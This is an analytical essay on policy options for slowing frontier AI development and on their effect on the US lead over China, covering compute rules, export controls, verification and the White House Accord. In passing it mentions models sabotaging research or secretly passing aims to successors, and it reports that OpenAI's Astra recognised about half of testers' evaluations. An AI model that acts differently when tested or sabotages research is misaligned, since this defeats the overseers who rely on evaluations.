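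In its calculations, the group assumes that the published research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so about 10% would effectively go to improving models. If a company had previously used half its compute for that purpose, the rule would mean a fivefold cut. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut would make AI-driven progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the effect follows a power law, a fivefold cut would make progress

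5^(log10 6) = about 3.5

times slower. The 18 months in the AI Futures Project's example would become more than five years.

The US lead wouldn't last that long. At that speed, US developers would lose about 0.71 months of progress every month. By the formula above, their lead would shrink by 0.41 months each month, so a seven-month lead would be gone after about 17 months.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic because of diminishing returns to compute. If the top US developers' 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months when nobody copies, smaller ratios are worth

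13 × ln(ratio)/ln(16)

months. The table assumes that developers in both countries used the same share of their compute for research before the rule.

| Research compute US developers keep | Ratio to Chinese developers | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 10 months |
| A fifth | 3.2 to 1 | 5 months |
| A tenth | 1.6 to 1 | 2 months |

In the table, a fivefold cut removes more than half of the lead, which then stops shrinking. In the previous calculation, the lead keeps shrinking until it disappears. The results differ because the table treats a cut as a one-time loss, which makes sense when new methods spread quickly between developers. The previous calculation treats it as a permanent slowdown, which makes sense when a company's own compute determines how fast it finds new methods. The AI Futures Project models its rule as starting when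 AI has automated programming, so the previous, more pessimistic calculation seems more relevant. Chinese copying would reduce the lead in both.

If US companies all divided their compute the same way beforehand, a percentage rule leaves the ratios of their research compute unchanged. A challenger with few customers would find it much harder to comply, because it might not have enough demand to use 70% of its chips.

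### Older models only

The AI Futures Project also proposes letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. People could still buy and use the newest models for anything else. The rule would have more effect if recursive self-improvement turned out to be fast, so the group hopes that people who doubt it will be fast would have little reason to object. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly pass its aims on to its successor.

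Compared with fixed shares of compute, this rule would allow faster progress while models are weak and slow it more when they are strong. That fits the group's preference for spending most of the available time late. But inspectors would have to look at what AI agents were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exceptions for safety work would make that decision harder.

The rule could give Chinese developers better research tools than American developers have. In early December 2026, it would have excluded every model that finished training after early March. The best OpenAI model on sale by early March, GPT-5.4 Pro, scores only about one ECI point higher than Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Moonshot has since released a newer model. Anthropic would do better because it already had Mythos Preview in February.

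Chinese researchers might also use American models that American researchers could not. ChinaTalk describes a large grey market that resells access to Claude in China through foreign accounts. This would be much less of a problem with a 60-to-90-day wait, since even a 90-day-old US model is usually better than anything a Chinese developer has. Under a nine-month rule, the US government would have to stop the grey market or accept that its own developers would use older tools than their rivals.

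### Caps on compute

A cap on the size of a training run doesn't limit the compute a company uses for experiments or for AI agents doing research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* therefore proposes a cap on all compute for research and development, with a progressive tax on use below the cap. A separate cap on training runs would make evasion harder. The hard limits are meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as loss of control, and the tax is meant for harms that grow gradually.

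A government could instead limit how fast total compute grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI systems' time horizons. A horizon that doubled every four months would then double every eight. The model assumes that better software can't keep speeding up progress without more compute. If recursive self-improvement made that possible, the limit could be much less effective.

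A fixed cap on compute narrows leads more directly than the other rules. If US developers had 16 units of research compute, Chinese developers had one, and a US law set the limit at four, the ratio would fall from 16:1 to 4:1 as soon as the law took effect. The ratio would keep falling as Chinese developers obtained more chips, and they could eventually pass the US limit.

A worldwide cap on compute would hold followers to the same limit as the leader. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, presents a draft treaty that would ban developing AI above a set amount of compute anywhere. Once the closest followers reached the limit, any remaining lead would come from better methods and data. A bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States, according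 to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

A cap can also hide a lead without removing it, because companies may keep buying chips they aren't allowed to use for training. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that a cap leads to a later burst of progress only if the cap ends suddenly or developers suddenly evade it, and only if progress can then largely return to where it would have been without the cap. If training compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, a two-year cap leaves room for a 16-fold jump. The country with more chips could then regain its lead quickly.

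The AI Futures Project has this worry about its own plan for a joint US–Chinese pause, and suggests "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a pause of a couple of years and compares the plan to a fairy tale, because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and self-interest. The comparison is fair for 2026, but the group is recommending the pause, not predicting it.

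### Export controls

The US government requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have got around this by renting the same chips in other countries' data centres. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November extends this requirement to certain foreign data centres that remotely provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators that already provide such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the department will consider each request separately.

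The rule could slow Moonshot considerably. The company has released a major model about every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if the company loses all foreign compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then come out around the middle of 2027. If each model were still as far behind the frontier at release, doubling the interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, because each model would go twice as long before being replaced.

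Z.ai has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The delay is weaker evidence of the new rule's effect, because the rule had been in force for only a few days. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on US companies' defences against distillation and expected the rule to add to it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that those defences mostly affect the later stages of training, and therefore the next few updates. He said losing foreign compute would affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

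The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the Chinese lag, now three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that somewhat favoured US models, so controls can't explain the whole gap.

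The earlier controls also did not prevent the Chinese model Kimi K3 from coming close to the best US models despite the gap in compute. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that China's lag could almost double without distillation. Chip controls are therefore only a partial barrier if they leave copying and foreign rentals untouched.

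Companies also adapt. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which reuses a model with 750 billion parameters, or trained weights. Z.ai says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times that size. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

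*There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (Graylin and Triolo, 2025) argued that controls had made China innovate faster and that the gap between the best models had effectively closed. Later measurements still put Chinese models several months behind, so the claim about the gap was wrong or at least premature. The argument that controls encourage self-reliance is stronger, because DeepSeek and others have more reason to get Huawei's chips working when Nvidia's are harder to rent. Controls may widen the lead for a few years and then become less effective.

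On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would restrict deploying the listed models abroad, but not access to them through websites or apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the government adopts a final list, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

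These controls would probably change the gap very little. US developers depend much less on Chinese technology than Chinese developers do on American chips and models, and most of what they learn from China comes from published work. The effect would be larger if Beijing used the licences to stop companies from publishing their best new models. Foreign developers would then have less to study, and foreign testers would find it harder to measure how far behind China was.

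### What enforcement needs

To check a rule about compute, an auditor has to know how many chips a company has and what each group of them is doing. To check a rule about older models, the auditor instead has to read records of what AI agents did and recognise which of it was research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive access to a company could do both, helped by interviews with whistleblowers and harsh penalties for cheating. It also suggests having AI do some of the reading, because a company can protect its secrets by wiping the AI's memory afterwards.

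Software could provide additional evidence. Some chips have a protected area that can certify which program ran, and a zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a claim about its computing without revealing the details. Companies would probably have to tamper with their own data centres to defeat these checks, and the group considers such tampering unlikely within the United States.

Governments are much better able to tamper with hardware than companies are, so for an agreement with China the group wants physical checks, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips. Chips exchange far more data during large training runs than when answering customers, so inspectors could also look for ways to modify a data centre so that it can run models but not train them. Neither method would find compute in an undeclared data centre.

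The chip supply chain makes hidden data centres harder to build. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that dependence on a very specific supply chain gives governments considerable leverage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) discusses a worldwide registry that would give every AI chip an identifier, along with ways to switch chips off remotely. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* notes that a criminal who gained control of the switch could disable legitimate users. A government could also abuse the switch, and a registry controlled by one country would give that country a new kind of power over other countries' AI.

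The two countries would have to agree on who inspects, which is harder than one government choosing its own auditors. The country that was behind might also suspect the leader of using inspections to study its methods. Checks that reveal only the amount and type of computing would reduce this problem, but the AI Futures Project says most of the hardware for them still needs development.

### The White House Accord and antitrust law

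On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee supervises everyone involved.

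The accord doesn't affect capability leads, because it doesn't limit compute or the speed of development. It also isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which adds that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so evaluators' findings about different companies may not be comparable. Still, an evaluator already inside each company could later help enforce a stricter rule.

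Voluntary limits are hard to keep when competitors are close. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers later told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, partly because it recognised about half of their tests. OpenAI released it anyway. The pause shows that a company can choose to slow down, but the company also decides how long the slowdown lasts.

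Companies could solve this problem by agreeing to slow down together. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on how well models predict text. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be.

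Such an agreement could break US antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from jointly restricting what they produce. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Public statements are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed limit on compute would be, but even an unsuccessful lawsuit could discourage companies from talking.

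Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can share safety research without agreeing to release less, but agreeing to a common limit on speed is legally much riskier.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let companies use safety talks to divide up the market or keep out newcomers. Guidance avoids that danger, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid most of the difficulty, since the companies wouldn't need to agree with each other.

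### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Tech Trenches argues that Amodei's proposed law would protect companies like Anthropic. A company that has just listed its shares in an $81 billion offering can afford government tests, embedded evaluators and long waits, while a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with much less money. Chinese critics have a related complaint. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times accusing Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies".

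Amodei answers that the law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. That helps small companies but not a serious challenger. The objection is strongest against fixed costs such as audits. It is weaker against waiting periods and absolute caps, which burden the leader most because they stop it from using its best models or its extra chips. A government could also pay for testing at companies with little revenue.

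Anthropic's lobbying gives critics another reason for suspicion. Tech Trenches reports that a draft bill the company had promoted in Congress would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the draft leaked in October, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change that part. In his November essay, Amodei said states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, a position Zvi welcomed. The later position is better for competitors and the public, but no published bill in Congress contains it.

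Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would accept a rule only if it neither concentrated power in a few companies nor penalised the more cautious ones. They prefer limits that would apply only once automated research crossed a danger threshold. Companies would then have to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading existing AI. These limits would not affect challengers before then, but a challenger that arrived later would have less room to catch up.

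### Do the rules hand the lead to China?

The other common objection is that China would keep going while the United States slowed down. Amodei partly agrees, since he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Astral Codex Ten replied in November 2025 that the cost of safety rules was tiny compared with a tenfold advantage in compute, which it estimated was worth a lead of one to two years. That was a good answer for the reporting and testing rules then under discussion, but it doesn't cover a rule that would take away most of the compute companies use for research.

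A 60-to-90-day wait might take two to three months off a seven-month lead, a substantial loss that would still leave the United States ahead. Fixed shares of compute could erase the whole lead in less than two years. The government could relax the rules if China came close, provided officials noticed in time. The AI Futures Project also thinks China might adopt similar rules for its own safety, but that isn't guaranteed.

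Supporters of pacing also want to slow China directly. Amodei backs three bills on chip controls, according to Zvi, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If that reduction lasted, it would widen the lead and give the United States more time for a slowdown.

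Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may come to regret cutting off their rivals. If Chinese developers responded by inventing more of their own methods, they would depend less on new American models, and each month of a later US slowdown would shorten the lead by more than 0.58 months.
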